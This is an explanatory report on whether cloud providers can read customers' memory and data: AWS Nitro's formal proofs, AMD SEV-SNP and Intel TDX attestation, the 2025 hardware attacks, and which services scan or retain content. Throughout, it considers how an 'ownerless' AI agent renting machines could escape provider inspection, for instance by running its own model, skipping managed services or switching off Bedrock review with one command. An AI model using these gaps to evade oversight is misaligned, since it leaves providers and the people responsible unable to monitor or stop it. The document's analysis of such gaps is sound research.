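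AWS's later descriptions of what the verification covers are more modest. Mulligan's announcement claimed functional correctness for "all operations". Saidi, writing in June 2026, limits the verification to the core hypercalls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. Chong and colleagues add power management, various utility calls and part of the handling of aborts, which occur when an instance does something the processor cannot complete, such as using an unmapped address. They list the management of PCI devices and of the virtual interrupt controller, which passes signals from devices to an instance, as future work. The later, narrower accounts are probably more reliable.

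The gap in device management matters because Nitro's disks and network connections appear to an instance as PCI devices, and a device can often read and write memory without the processor's help. If the Engine gave a device access to the wrong memory, that device might bypass the isolation that AWS has proved elsewhere. Nobody has reported such a fault, and AWS tests this code like the rest, but its mathematical proofs do not yet cover it.

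The proofs also rest on assumptions. They cover code written in Rust, but the processor runs machine instructions compiled from it, so a compiler fault could introduce an error that the proofs miss. The processor must also behave as the model describes. If the model left out how long an operation takes, for example, the proofs could not rule out a leak through timing. People also wrote the specification, and a mistake in it could lead to a valid proof of the wrong property.

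AWS uses other methods on some of these weak points. It tested the real code against the specification. It also used separate tools, called Iris and Verus, to prove that the locks that stop two processors from changing the same data at once are correct. *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026) describes Verus as an open-source program that automatically checks code against a mathematical specification.

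An earlier project gives some reason to trust the approach. According to Amazon Science, the developers of seL4, a small operating-system core verified in Isabelle/HOL, have found no bugs in the verified parts. They still test the unverified parts and the assumptions they cannot express mathematically.

Saidi calls Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor. But in 2021 Columbia Engineering described its own SeKVM as the first formally verified system for cloud computing, and Mulligan credits SeKVM as an inspiration. Amazon Science claims only that Nitro's is the first verified hypervisor in a commercial cloud, which is easier to defend.

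### Which instances have the Engine

Saidi reports that the Engine is available on all Graviton5 instances and that customers cannot turn it off. The first to go on general sale were M9g and M9gd, on 10 June 2026. C9g and C9gd also have it, and in *Amazon EC2 C9g and C9gd instances are now available in Asia Pacific* (2026), AWS promises mathematical assurance that workloads are isolated from AWS operators as well as from other customers. AWS has since added the memory-heavy R9g and R9gd. Dotson's *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (2026) reports that AWS announced more Graviton5 instances in December, and by Saidi's account these should have the Engine too.

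AWS's announcements of the Engine do not name any GPU instance. The newest GPU machines, the P7 family, went on general sale on 1 December 2026 with Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform (Buck, 2026, *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2*). Haranas's account of the launch mentions the new Nitro Cards and "enhanced security through Nitro", but not the Isolation Engine. AWS may extend the Engine to GPU instances later, but for now customers who rent the machines best suited to large AI models have AWS's general promise that staff cannot see their data, without the proofs.

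An AI agent does not always need such a machine. AWS's *Amazon EC2 M9g and M9gd general purpose instances are now available* (2026) recommends M9g for "agentic AI", including code generation and multi-step tasks. So the strongest evidence that staff cannot read memory applies to cheap, general-purpose machines, which an agent with little money would be more likely to rent than a rack of GPUs.

### Who can check the proofs

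A computer-checked proof should be easy for outsiders to verify, because they do not have to trust the person who wrote it. But they need the proof, the code it covers and the specification. Saidi wrote in June 2026 that AWS planned to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs, but gave no date.

Outsiders have had access to some of the surrounding material. AWS published AutoCorrode, the general-purpose library it used to reason about Rust code, so other researchers can examine the method and apply it to their own programs. Attendees of a 2026 tutorial at PLDI, a programming languages conference, could work through examples from the Engine's proofs. AWS has also published a whitepaper on the Engine. According to Amazon Science, it discusses the scope and assumptions in more detail, and Wilson describes it as "open for public review".

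That phrase covers less than it may suggest. Readers of a whitepaper can question the argument and look for missing assumptions, but they need the full files to run the proof or check whether the specification permits an information flow that it should not. Specialists who know the work from talks and tutorials have more evidence to assess than NCC had for the hypervisor. Customers still have to rely on AWS's assurance that the complete proof exists and matches the software on their hosts. That assurance is fairly credible, since the researchers have put their names to technical claims that AWS intends to let outsiders check.

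### Why a proof does not bind the next version

Even if AWS had proved everything, including the firmware on the cards, and outsiders had checked every line, AWS could still read a customer's memory next month by installing different software. A proof about one program guarantees nothing about the program that replaces it, and AWS writes and signs the replacements.

Hosts check that an update carries AWS's signature, but AWS's build pipeline could in principle sign a program that has no proof. Saidi promises that AWS will maintain the proofs as it adds features. This is a sensible policy, but AWS could change it.

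If AWS decided to look inside instances, it could add a hypercall to the Engine that copied an instance's memory to an investigator. The existing confidentiality proof would then fail, and engineers who reran it would see the failure. AWS could avoid this by adding the copy to the list of permitted flows. Isabelle/HOL would accept a proof of the new, weaker property, and AWS could still describe the Engine as formally verified. AWS could also leave the Engine alone and change the firmware on the EBS card to collect what the instance writes to disk. The proofs would be unaffected because they don't cover the card.

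The proofs would at least make some of these changes easier to spot, because someone comparing two versions of the specification could notice a new permitted flow much more easily than a few suspicious lines in a large program. At present, though, most of the people who can make that comparison work for AWS.

Any such change would also have to pass the reviews, automated tests and staged rollout that AWS applies to all Nitro software. Redford and Kuan judged these controls strong enough to stop a malicious person with operator or developer access from adding unauthorised functions. But a function that AWS's management had approved would be authorised. The reviewers, who are AWS employees, could object, resign or tell a journalist, but they could not overrule the company.

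The controls would still make a change slow and hard to hide, partly because of the ban on special versions for single hosts. They almost completely prevent the company from secretly looking at one account within an afternoon, but they are much less effective if it is willing to spend some months and let a few dozen of its staff know.

Redford and Kuan also argue from motive that employees have no reason to want access to customer data, and that giving them access would run against AWS's commercial interests. Wilson's slides make a similar appeal by quoting a commentator who has spent a decade as "a professional thorn in this company's side" and nevertheless believes that Amazon takes data privacy very seriously. This argument is persuasive for the dental practice, because AWS has nothing to gain from the practice's X-rays and a great deal to lose.

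The argument is weaker for a suspected ownerless AI agent, because AWS might have a reason to look, especially if the agent were attacking other customers. A government might also order AWS to look. AWS would have to weigh what it could learn from one instance against a promise it has made to all its customers, and it might well keep the promise. But no one could predict that decision from NCC's review or the proofs.

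If AWS published the code and proofs for every version of Nitro, outsiders could inspect them, and AWS would find it harder to change how Nitro works unnoticed. Customers would also need a way to check that their host was running a version that outsiders had inspected.

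## What do encrypted memory and attestation add?

A confidential virtual machine lets customers rely on the processor instead of the provider's account of its own software. The processor encrypts the machine's memory and keeps the key from the hypervisor. It can also issue an attestation, a signed statement about what software the machine has started. The provider still owns the host and runs the hypervisor, but if the hypervisor copied the customer's memory, it would get only encrypted bytes. AWS could in principle get into an ordinary Nitro instance by changing software it controls, but to get into a confidential virtual machine, a provider would also need the chip maker's help or a flaw in the chip.

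### A key the hypervisor cannot read

AMD's version is Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), which dates from 2016. AMD (2020) explains that each virtual machine can have its own encryption key, which the hardware generates at random and stores where software cannot directly read it. When the dental practice's program opens an X-ray, the processor decrypts the data for that program and encrypts whatever the program writes back to memory. In 2017 AMD extended the protection to the registers, the small stores in the processor that hold the values a program is working on.

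Encryption alone does not stop a hypervisor from tampering with memory. The hypervisor could save an encrypted block and put it back an hour later, which might restore an old list of authorised users without anyone decrypting it. The current version, SEV-SNP, prevents this. When a virtual machine reads its private memory, it gets either the value it last wrote there or an error. To enforce this, the processor keeps a table of which machine owns each four-kilobyte page of memory, and only the owner can write to a page.

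AMD designed the earlier versions for a hypervisor that might have bugs but was not malicious. It designed SEV-SNP on the assumption that the hypervisor, the host's firmware and device drivers, the other virtual machines and every attached device are malicious. On an AWS host, the attached devices would include the Nitro Cards. A virtual machine can exchange data with attached devices only through shared, unencrypted memory pages, so it has to encrypt its own network traffic and disk.

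Intel's equivalent is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). A small program signed by Intel, the TDX module, runs in a reserved part of memory and sits between the hypervisor and the protected machines. The hypervisor calls the module to create or run a machine, and the module clears the processor's registers before returning control. If other software tries to read the machine's private memory, the processor returns a fixed pattern, so the software can't see even the encrypted bytes.

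Neither design prevents the provider from switching off a virtual machine. AMD guarantees that the hypervisor can end one at any time, and Intel says its design does not aim to prevent denial of service by the hypervisor. A provider that suspected a virtual machine was running an ownerless AI agent could therefore shut it down, even though it couldn't read the machine's memory.

"Encrypted memory" can also mean something weaker. AWS encrypts memory against physical tampering on all instances with Graviton2 or later processors and on those with recent AMD and Intel chips. This encryption does not by itself keep out the hypervisor, because the processor decrypts data for any software that is allowed to read it. Only instances with SEV-SNP switched on have their own key.

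### From start-up to the release of a secret

The hypervisor loads a confidential virtual machine's initial software, so a dishonest provider could load an altered version that sent the practice's records elsewhere. Encrypted memory would then protect the altered version. Attestation lets the practice check which software was loaded before it sends any secrets. *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022) describes the steps.

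As the hypervisor loads each page of memory, a separate security processor on AMD's chip adds it to a running fingerprint, or digest. It uses a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short number that changes unpredictably if the data changes at all. Slightly simplified, the rule is:

new digest = Hash(old digest, page, details of the page)

Suppose the software fills three pages, A, B and C. The first digest depends on A, the second on the first digest and B, and the third on the second digest and C. Altering one character in A changes all three digests, and loading the pages in a different order changes the final one. The final digest is the machine's measurement. The practice can calculate the expected measurement in advance from its own copy of the software.

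Once the machine is running, it generates a pair of keys and asks the security processor for a report. The request passes through the hypervisor encrypted. The report contains the measurement, an identifier for the chip and the version numbers of AMD's firmware. It also has 64 bytes that the machine can fill with any data, and the machine uses them for a fingerprint of its new public key.

The security processor signs the report with a key derived from a secret unique to that chip and from the firmware versions. AMD issues a certificate for that key. The practice's office computer checks the signature and certificates, then compares the measurement with the expected value. If they match, the computer encrypts the patient database password with the machine's public key and sends it. Only the machine that requested the report has the matching private key.

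The practice cannot put the password in the software it gives the provider, because the hypervisor handles the first memory pages before the processor encrypts them. The provider may therefore be able to identify the program a machine starts with, and might recognise an ordinary agent program. This helps an investigator only a little, because the model's weights, its instructions and the keys to its money could all arrive later over an encrypted connection.

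The report also shows what the machine's policy permits, including whether the host may use AMD's debugging commands, so a customer who reads it can tell if the provider started the machine with debugging allowed. TDX reports also show whether debugging is allowed. Many customers probably never check the report, and a provider could give them an unprotected machine and describe it as confidential.

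Firmware versions matter because the chips' software has flaws. Google Cloud disclosed a vulnerability in Intel's TDX firmware in February 2026 and one affecting SEV-SNP machines in April 2026. A customer can refuse to release secrets to a host with outdated firmware. On AMD's chips, the hypervisor can make the reported version older than the installed one, but not newer.

Powell calls the party that makes these checks the "guest owner", but the procedure does not require a person. A program that knows the expected measurement and holds the secret can decide whether to release the secret. An AI agent could therefore use attestation to check a machine it had rented.

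### Carrying the protection over to a GPU

A GPU cannot use memory that only the main processor can decrypt. Nvidia's confidential computing therefore links a protected GPU to a confidential virtual machine, which needs a processor with Intel TDX or AMD SEV (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). Nvidia's driver inside the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU first agree on a shared key. The driver then encrypts data, such as a prompt, and puts it in a shared area of memory called a bounce buffer, where anyone who looks sees only the encrypted version. The GPU copies the data out and decrypts it inside its own protected memory.

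This copying takes time. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs can also connect to a compatible processor over a directly encrypted link, without the bounce buffer. Blackwell also encrypts traffic between GPUs, which the older Hopper generation leaves unencrypted even when a customer protects eight GPUs together.

The GPU has its own attestation check, which must succeed before programs can run on it. According to Intel (2026), Intel and Nvidia have combined the two checks into one procedure that covers both the virtual machine and its GPUs. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, Nvidia extends its support to the newer Rubin platform and lists model weights and prompts among the things it protects.

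Nvidia also reduces what the host can observe from outside. In full confidential mode, it turns off the GPU's performance counters, because someone could use them to infer what a program is doing. It limits the server's remote management controller to anonymous information about the card's health. A provider would keep its billing and traffic records but lose some of the finer measurements that might distinguish training a model from running one.

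The keys for the virtual machine and the GPU exist only while the machine runs, and the hardware destroys them when the provider shuts the machine down or resets the GPU. An investigator who shut the machine down to stop a suspected agent would not then be able to examine what had been in the agent's memory.

### AWS or the chip maker

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes this approach as having one company run the chip, another secure it, and the customer control the data. On an ordinary Nitro instance, AWS runs the host and also secures it, using software (the Nitro Isolation Engine on Graviton5 hosts) that controls which memory each instance can reach. On a confidential virtual machine, AMD or Intel secures the processor, and Nvidia secures the GPU if there is one.

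A provider that wanted to read a suspected workload's memory could not approve the necessary firmware itself, because the chip maker is a separate company. It would have to persuade AMD or Intel to sign firmware that weakened the product for everyone, and a careful customer might see the new version number and withhold its secrets. The chip makers are not necessarily more honest than AWS, however, and their products are not necessarily easier to inspect. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) found in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that Nvidia's system has proprietary components and undocumented functions, which make it difficult for outside researchers to assess.

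AWS also lets customers shut out their own staff, using a separate feature called Nitro Enclaves. AWS treats this as a second kind of confidential computing.

An enclave is a small virtual machine that the customer splits off from an instance it already rents. The hypervisor builds it from at least one full processor core and a fixed amount of memory that the instance gives up. The instance and the enclave then share no cores or memory, as AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes. The enclave has no ordinary network connection or permanent storage, and by default nobody can log in to it, including the instance's administrator. The dental practice might use one for the program that matches X-rays to patients' names, so that the person who maintains its computers could not read the list. AWS claims that an enclave has the same protection against AWS's own staff as any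 other Nitro instance.

Enclaves are too restricted for many programs, so AWS also offers attestable machine images. These are templates from which a customer can start a whole instance and later prove what was started, using the startup record kept by NitroTPM, a virtual TPM. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* recommends removing every means of logging in, making the storage read-only and putting a firewall inside the instance. An instance set up this way has normal network access, but neither AWS nor the customer can enter it.

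| Arrangement | Whom the customer trusts to keep memory private | Who has no way in | Who vouches for the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Nitro instance | AWS | AWS operators | Nobody, unless the customer sets up attestation |
| Nitro Enclave | AWS | AWS operators and the customer's administrators | AWS |
| Attestable image without logins | AWS | AWS operators and the customer's administrators | AWS |
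| SEV-SNP or TDX virtual machine | AMD or Intel | The provider's operators and hypervisor | AMD or Intel |
| The same with a protected Nvidia GPU | AMD or Intel, and Nvidia | The provider's operators and hypervisor | AMD or Intel, and Nvidia |

AWS says NitroTPM's proof covers the instance's software, drivers and start-up. A sceptical customer therefore cannot use it to check the hypervisor and cards underneath. AWS also offers SEV-SNP on some instances, so a customer can combine the two approaches. AMD's chip would then keep the instance's memory encrypted even if the Nitro hypervisor were changed.

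When a machine shuts out its own administrators, finding the person responsible for it may not reveal what it has been doing. Suppose a developer starts an AI agent from an attestable image with no logins and then loses interest, or dies. AWS might trace the developer or an heir through the account, and that person could ask AWS to stop the instance. But they could not log in to see what the agent had been doing, and could find out only if the developer had built in a way for it to report. The owner of an ordinary instance could usually log in and check.

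### What Azure and Google offer on GPUs

On Azure and Google Cloud, customers get this protection for GPU work only if they choose it, and they have few options. In March 2026 Microsoft listed one family of confidential GPU machines on Azure, which combines SEV-SNP with Nvidia's H100. It comes in one size, with one GPU and 94 gigabytes of GPU memory. At one byte per weight, it could hold a model of perhaps 80 billion weights and its working data. In February Microsoft also announced the general availability of newer confidential machines with Intel TDX (simranparkhe, 2026, *Announcing general availability of Azure Intel® TDX confidential VMs*). These are general-purpose and memory-heavy machines, in separate series that a customer also has to select.

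Google has two confidential VM types with a GPU, each with just one. The first pairs an Nvidia H100 with Intel TDX and has been generally available since July 2025. The second, released as a preview in June 2026, pairs an Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 with AMD SEV, an older technology that lacks the protection against tampering in SEV-SNP, which Nvidia recommends. AMD describes SEV as a guard against a hypervisor that has flaws but isn't malicious, so it gives less assurance against a provider that deliberately tries to look inside.

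According to Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU*, a customer who wants a confidential instance has to create a new machine of the right type, connect to it, install drivers and switch on the GPU's confidential mode. The customer cannot convert an existing instance. Google charges extra for the protection but waives the fees on the RTX PRO 6000 machine during the preview. It rents the H100 machine only for a fixed period of up to seven days or as spot capacity, which Google can take back when needed.

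Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* also rules out joining confidential GPU machines into clusters, and the protection is unavailable on Google's own AI chips (TPUs). An agent running a very large model would therefore struggle to find a suitable confidential machine on either platform. By contrast, AWS's promise of no operator access covers its eight-GPU machines by default.

Customers on Azure and Google have to opt in to confidential machines, so the provider has a record of who did. That record would be weak evidence of anything suspicious, since the obvious buyers are hospitals and banks. A provider that investigated accounts merely for opting in would mostly be investigating those customers.

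### The physical attacks of 2025

In the autumn of 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on these protections, all requiring physical access to the server. The first, WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, broke the attestation of SGX, an older Intel technology that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine. The equipment cost under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*.

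In the cheaper Battering RAM attack, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham needed only limited access to the motherboard and less than €50 of hardware to extract sensitive information from servers protected by Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV. KU Leuven said such access could come from data-centre maintenance staff or government surveillance, and warned that an attacker could avoid leaving a trace.

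*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), by the WireTap researchers and a colleague, showed that the newest systems were also vulnerable, including TDX and SEV-SNP on servers with current DDR5 memory. The team again spent under $1,000, whereas earlier work had estimated that comparable equipment cost about $170,000. They needed control of the host's operating system as well as access to the hardware. They extracted an Intel attestation key that let them forge reports from machines with no protection. They also passed Nvidia's check while running work on an unprotected GPU, so a customer could have received a perfect report about a machine that the host could read.

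The chip makers replied that they had never promised to stop attacks of this kind. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no fix because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel takes the same position on scope in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD's 2020 paper had already excluded attacks on the memory connection of a running machine, calling them very complex. That exclusion was easier to defend when the equipment seemed very expensive.

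Customers who choose a confidential virtual machine therefore still have to trust the provider to keep the data centre physically secure. Chuang and colleagues agree and advise users to make sure they trust their cloud provider. Some customers now also check that a processor is in a known data centre before sending it secrets. This protects them from an attacker running a server somewhere else, but not from the data centre's owner.

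In theory, a provider could use this method on a suspected ownerless agent. The parts are cheap, but the work would need specialists, and someone would have to open a server that might be running other customers' machines. The server would generally have to be turned off first, which would erase the agent's memory and keys. The provider would also be breaking a protection it had sold. A government might accept all this for a single target of great importance, but a team that handles thousands of abuse complaints a week could not do it routinely.

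### What a host can infer without decrypting anything

A provider also controls the host's software, which can observe how a protected machine behaves. The protections described in AMD's 2020 paper don't prevent "fingerprinting", which means trying to work out which program a machine is running from its pattern of memory use and from performance counters. AMD reasoned that customers care more about their data than about which program handles it. That is sensible for the dental practice, which has little reason to hide its choice of database software. But fingerprinting could help an investigator looking for an AI agent, who wants to know what kind of program is running.

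In some cases the content leaks too. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) showed that a host could recover users' prompts to a language model running under Intel TDX from a single record of the machine's memory use. According to the paper, most deployments exclude such side channels from their threat model, so application developers have to deal with them, often without suitable tools.

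This is probably the known weakness that a provider's investigators could most easily adapt, because it doesn't require anyone to be in the data centre. Turning a laboratory result into a reliable method would still take considerable research, and the provider would be deliberately attacking its own customer. An agent's developers could also change its software to leak less. Fingerprinting seems more realistic as a source of hints, for example that a machine spends its time running a language model, though many legitimate customers' machines do the same.

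### What a measurement identifies

Attestation does little to help an investigator find out what is running. The processor signs a report on the software, but the customer's machine requests that report, and the customer decides who gets to rely on it. The provider may know the measurement of the software it loaded, but it learns little from that measurement unless it can match it to a known program.

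A match would be only partly informative. AMD's measurement covers only the software loaded at launch. TDX has additional registers for software loaded later, but the program inside the machine has to record it there. An AI agent that downloads new tools or writes its own code could soon be running software that no measurement covers.

Even a complete measurement would not identify anyone responsible. SEV-SNP reports have a field for the owner, which Powell explains with the question "Is this you?", but it contains only the fingerprint of a key that the customer supplied. The customer can recognise its own key, but an outsider cannot tell from the fingerprint who created the key or whether that person is still alive.

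A customer could use an attestation report to prove to someone else what software it runs, but the report doesn't show whether anyone is responsible for that software. Two customers might run the same openly available agent on identical machines, where one checks its work every morning and the other abandoned it a year ago, leaving it to pay its bills from its own earnings. Both machines would produce the same measurement, with valid signatures from AMD. To tell the two cases apart, the provider would have to look at the accounts and try to reach a person.

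## Which cloud services still let the provider read or scan content?

Few cloud customers rent only machines. The dental practice might also keep copies of its X-rays in an AWS storage service, keep its appointments in a database that AWS maintains, and draft letters to patients with an AI model that AWS hosts. AWS's own software processes the practice's data in each of these services, and whether staff can read that data depends on how AWS built the service. An AI agent can avoid such services by keeping everything on its own instance, but any content it puts in them is outside the machine that Nitro protects.

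### AWS services without operator access

AWS names five services whose operators have no technical means of reaching customer data: EC2; the key service KMS; Lambda, which runs a customer's short programs on demand ("serverless functions"); EKS, which runs the open-source software Kubernetes to spread programs across a group of machines; and Wickr, an encrypted messaging service. The list is probably incomplete, because AWS presents these as examples and describes most of Bedrock, its service for hosted AI models, in the same terms.

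Wickr encrypts a message on the sender's device and decrypts it on the recipient's, so AWS's servers handle only the encrypted version. Lambda has to run the customer's program, so the program and its data are readable in the memory of a machine that AWS manages. AWS promises that no employee has a way to get them out. If AWS decided to scan content automatically, it could add a scanner for Lambda to its own servers, but for Wickr it would have to change the app on customers' devices.

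NCC Group conducted an outside review of EKS at AWS's request and found that the design supported all eight claims assessed (Natesan and Leadbeater, 2025, *Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service Platform Architecture Security Review*). Like NCC's earlier review of Nitro, this one relied on interviews and AWS's documents, without hands-on testing. It mainly covered the control plane, the machines AWS runs to decide where each of a customer's programs goes. Operators can use only approved commands on those machines.

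AWS operators keep some access to information that AWS doesn't count as customer content, because they need it to diagnose faults. AWS's definition of content excludes resource identifiers, tags and access rules. An agent on EKS that labelled its programs "wallet" and "copy-7" might therefore reveal what it is, even though no operator could read the programs.

For its other services, AWS limits each employee's access to the systems their job requires, and only for as long as they need it. It logs that access and adds further controls when staff have to enter a system that may hold customer data, for example to fix a fault. Because AWS needs these controls, its staff presumably can enter some of these systems.

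Customers could easily miss this distinction because AWS also publishes a table of well over a hundred services that gives every one, from EC2 to the storage and database services, the same tick under "No remote access". A footnote makes exceptions for access that the customer requests, that AWS needs to prevent fraud and abuse, or that the law requires. On EC2, the abuse exception gives an investigator no means of reading memory, but on a service that staff can enter, it might be enough to let an investigator read customer content.

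### Storage and databases

Amazon S3 is an object storage service, where customers upload whole files and fetch them over the network. S3 usually encrypts a file after receiving it and decrypts it before sending it back, so AWS's servers handle the readable X-ray both times. If the practice uses a customer-managed key, AWS needs the practice's authorisation to use it, as with an encrypted EBS volume. This is a strong obstacle for an investigator, but AWS doesn't list S3 among its services without operator access. Customers can keep AWS's systems from handling readable files by encrypting them before uploading.

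Data written to an unencrypted EBS volume leaves the host in readable form and is stored that way on AWS's storage servers. AWS's claim about staff access does not cover these volumes.

A managed database has to read what it stores. If the practice asks for every patient due a check-up in March, the database must compare dates, which it cannot do with ordinary encrypted text. AWS also installs and updates the database software. Nitro helps less here because it keeps out the people who administer the host, but a managed database also needs people or tools to administer the software inside the instance. AWS's promise for its managed databases, such as RDS, Aurora and DynamoDB, is best read as a promise to restrict and log access.

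An investigator might therefore learn more about an agent that keeps its notes in a managed database than about one that keeps them on an encrypted volume. Agents built by ordinary developers may well use managed databases for convenience, but an agent trying to hide could easily do without one.

### Hosted AI models

Bedrock lets customers send prompts to models from several companies without renting a machine to run them. The prompt has to be readable when it reaches the model. In December 2025 AWS introduced Mantle, a system for running models on Bedrock that follows Nitro's approach. According to AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, nobody can log in to the underlying machines, which accept only signed software, and no operator from AWS, the customer or the model's developer can read prompts or answers.

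That is no longer true of every model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes Bedrock as a service with no operator access, subject to several exceptions:

- For OpenAI's models, apart from four with openly available weights, AWS keeps traffic that a classifier has flagged for up to 30 days. A classifier is a program that sorts content into categories, in this case to find possible abuse. Further checks on the stored traffic are automated.
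- For Anthropic's Claude Fable models, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may read some of it. Some large customers are exempt until the end of December 2026.
- For images, AWS checks automatically for child sexual abuse material. It may store and review a suspected image to decide whether it is such material, and may report it to the authorities.

AWS is inconsistent about how much Fable traffic its staff may read. Its description of abuse detection mentions human review only of traffic that a classifier has flagged, but AWS's *Data retention*, which also covers the newest version, Fable 5.2, allows review of any request. Bedrock refuses requests to Fable unless the customer agrees to this review by changing a setting through the API. An agent with the account's credentials could change the setting with a single command. It could also choose Claude Opus 4.8, for which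 AWS stores nothing, whatever the setting.

A provider can add access to a system designed without it, as AWS did with Fable on Bedrock. When Fable 5 arrived in June 2026, AWS required customers to let it share their data with Anthropic, which demanded 30 days' storage and human review. AWS has since taken over the review and no longer shares the content. Reviewers did not need a login to Mantle, because AWS only had to keep a copy of the traffic where they could read it. The change came about six months after AWS had announced that no operator could see a prompt. AWS announced the change openly, and it applies only to customers who accept it.

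If AWS finds a possible violation, it may email questions to the account's registered address, and it may cut off a customer who doesn't reply. An abandoned agent could lose access to its model if nobody reads that email, though it might keep access if it can read and answer the email itself.

The table compares the services. "No means" is AWS's description of its own design.

| Service | Do AWS's systems handle readable content? | Can AWS's staff reach it? |
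|---|---|---|
| Rented machine (EC2) | Yes, in the host's memory and on the Nitro Cards | No means |
| Unencrypted EBS volume | Yes, including on the storage servers | Not covered by the "no means" claim |
| Object storage (S3) | Yes, unless the customer encrypts files first | Restricted and logged, with a further barrier if the customer controls the key |
| Serverless functions (Lambda) | Yes | No means |
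| Managed Kubernetes (EKS) | Yes | No means, but operators can reach some names, tags and settings |
| Key management (KMS) | Yes, data keys for a moment | No means |
| Messaging (Wickr) | No | No means |
| Managed databases (RDS, Aurora, DynamoDB) | Yes | Restricted and logged |
| Bedrock, most models | Yes | No means, except for suspected child abuse images |
| Bedrock, Claude Fable 5 to 5.2 | Yes, with copies kept for up to 30 days | Yes, AWS's reviewers may read it |

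### Why the screening stops at the rented machine

AWS can screen prompts on Bedrock because every prompt passes through software that AWS runs. If a customer instead rents a GPU instance, installs an open-weight model and sends it prompts from a program on the same machine, the prompts never leave the instance. AWS has no classifier there, and on Nitro its operators have no way to add one to a single customer's machine.

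AWS can also screen content outside Bedrock when it runs the software that serves the model. Customers can customize Amazon's Nova models and deploy them on SageMaker, a managed service for building and running models. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* explains that automated classifiers check traffic to these customized models for harmful content and that no human sees it.

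An ownerless agent that ran its own model on a rented machine would avoid all this. If it kept only its controlling program on a cheap instance, it would have to send its prompts to a model run by someone else, and those prompts would probably contain its goals, its recent actions and the results. The company running the model could then see what the agent was doing much more easily than the cloud provider could, if it kept the prompts and had a reason to examine them. Abuse classifiers might not provide that reason, because they are designed to detect harmful requests, and an agent quietly earning money to pay its bills might not make any.

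### Google's memory scanner

Google Cloud's Virtual Machine Threat Detection reads the memory of a customer's running virtual machine from the hypervisor, without pausing the machine or running any software inside it. It scans each machine as soon as the customer creates it and then every 30 minutes. Malicious software inside a virtual machine can often switch off a virus scanner that runs beside it, but it is much less able to interfere with a scanner in the hypervisor.

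The memory scan looks for two kinds of program, cryptocurrency miners and kernel-mode rootkits. Intruders often install miners on other people's cloud machines because the victim pays for the computing. To find them, the scanner compares fingerprints of memory pages with those of known mining programs, searches for patterns such as the constants in a mining calculation, and uses the names of running applications and how much processor time each takes. A kernel-mode rootkit hides an intruder by altering the core of the operating system, so the scanner compares the core's code in memory with the code that should be there. A separate scan copies the machine's disks at least once a day and checks the copies for known malware.

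The customer decides whether the scan runs. When Google introduced the scanner, customers had to opt in, according to Google Cloud's *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection*. Google now turns it on by default for customers who have joined the Premium tier of its Security Command Center since July 2022, but their administrators can turn it off, according to Google Cloud's *Use Virtual Machine Threat Detection*. The results go to the customer and can include a suspicious program's name, its location on the disk and the options used to start it. An agent that managed its own account would have little reason to pay for the Premium tier.

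Google's automated systems process the memory, which is different from a staff member logging in. But the scanner shows that a large commercial provider can routinely inspect memory and still attract business customers. Google built it into the hypervisor that manages all its virtual machines, so scanning a suspect who hadn't asked for it would probably require changes to policy and settings more than new engineering, whereas AWS would have to build the tool first.

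Finding an AI agent this way would be harder than finding a miner. Google's published list includes about 70 mining programs and families, but no AI software. Google could add fingerprints for the common programs that run language models, and the options recorded with a match might show which model was being used. However, software for running a language model is now quite ordinary, while a miner on a company's server is usually a sign of trouble. The scanner would flag thousands of legitimate customers, and a memory fingerprint would not show which workloads had no owner.

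The scanner does not work on confidential virtual machines or on machines with Arm processors, and the disk scan cannot read disks encrypted with keys that the customer manages or supplies. Customers can also turn on Google's disk scan for EC2 machines, but not the memory scan, which depends on Google's hypervisor.

### Smaller GPU hosts and marketplaces

Many AI developers rent GPUs from smaller companies, sometimes called neoclouds, or from individual server owners through marketplaces. Some of these hosts can see almost everything on an unprotected machine, including a model's prompts, answers and weights, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) points out.

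Access is even easier where the customer rents a container instead of a virtual machine. A container is a set of programs that the operating system keeps apart from others, but all the containers on a host share its kernel, the core of that system. Whoever administers the host can look into any of them with ordinary tools. In *Pod Security*, the GPU marketplace Lium warns customers that on its ordinary machines the server's owner can read their files and their programs' memory, intercept unencrypted traffic, and replace the container. It recommends machines with Intel TDX for anything secret.

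Other marketplaces rely more on the machine owner's good behaviour. In *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance*, Vast.ai argues that hosts have "limited incentive" to look at customers' data, because they would risk a reputation that took time to build and would have to work out which data was worth stealing. Its data-centre partners also hold security certificates and sign data-protection agreements. Testers for SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0* confirmed that a Vast.ai customer gets a container, and complained that the marketplace discloses little more than the country of the company behind a machine. Runpod's *Keeping Data Secure* likewise describes containers on shared hardware in data centres run by partners. Runpod says it does not actively monitor workloads on this service, but this is a policy rather than a technical limit on its access.

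Some networks try to keep a computer's owner out of the customer's workload. Salad, which rents out other people's computers, runs each customer's container in a virtual machine. According to Salad's *The orchestration cloud*, it destroys the virtual machine and bans the computer if anything tries to get in. This should stop a curious owner but may not stop a determined one, who still controls the hardware and the system under the virtual machine. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter network called Targon. Its designers assume that any of its anonymous hosts might try to read memory, so it uses only confidential virtual machines and repeats the attestation about every 72 minutes.

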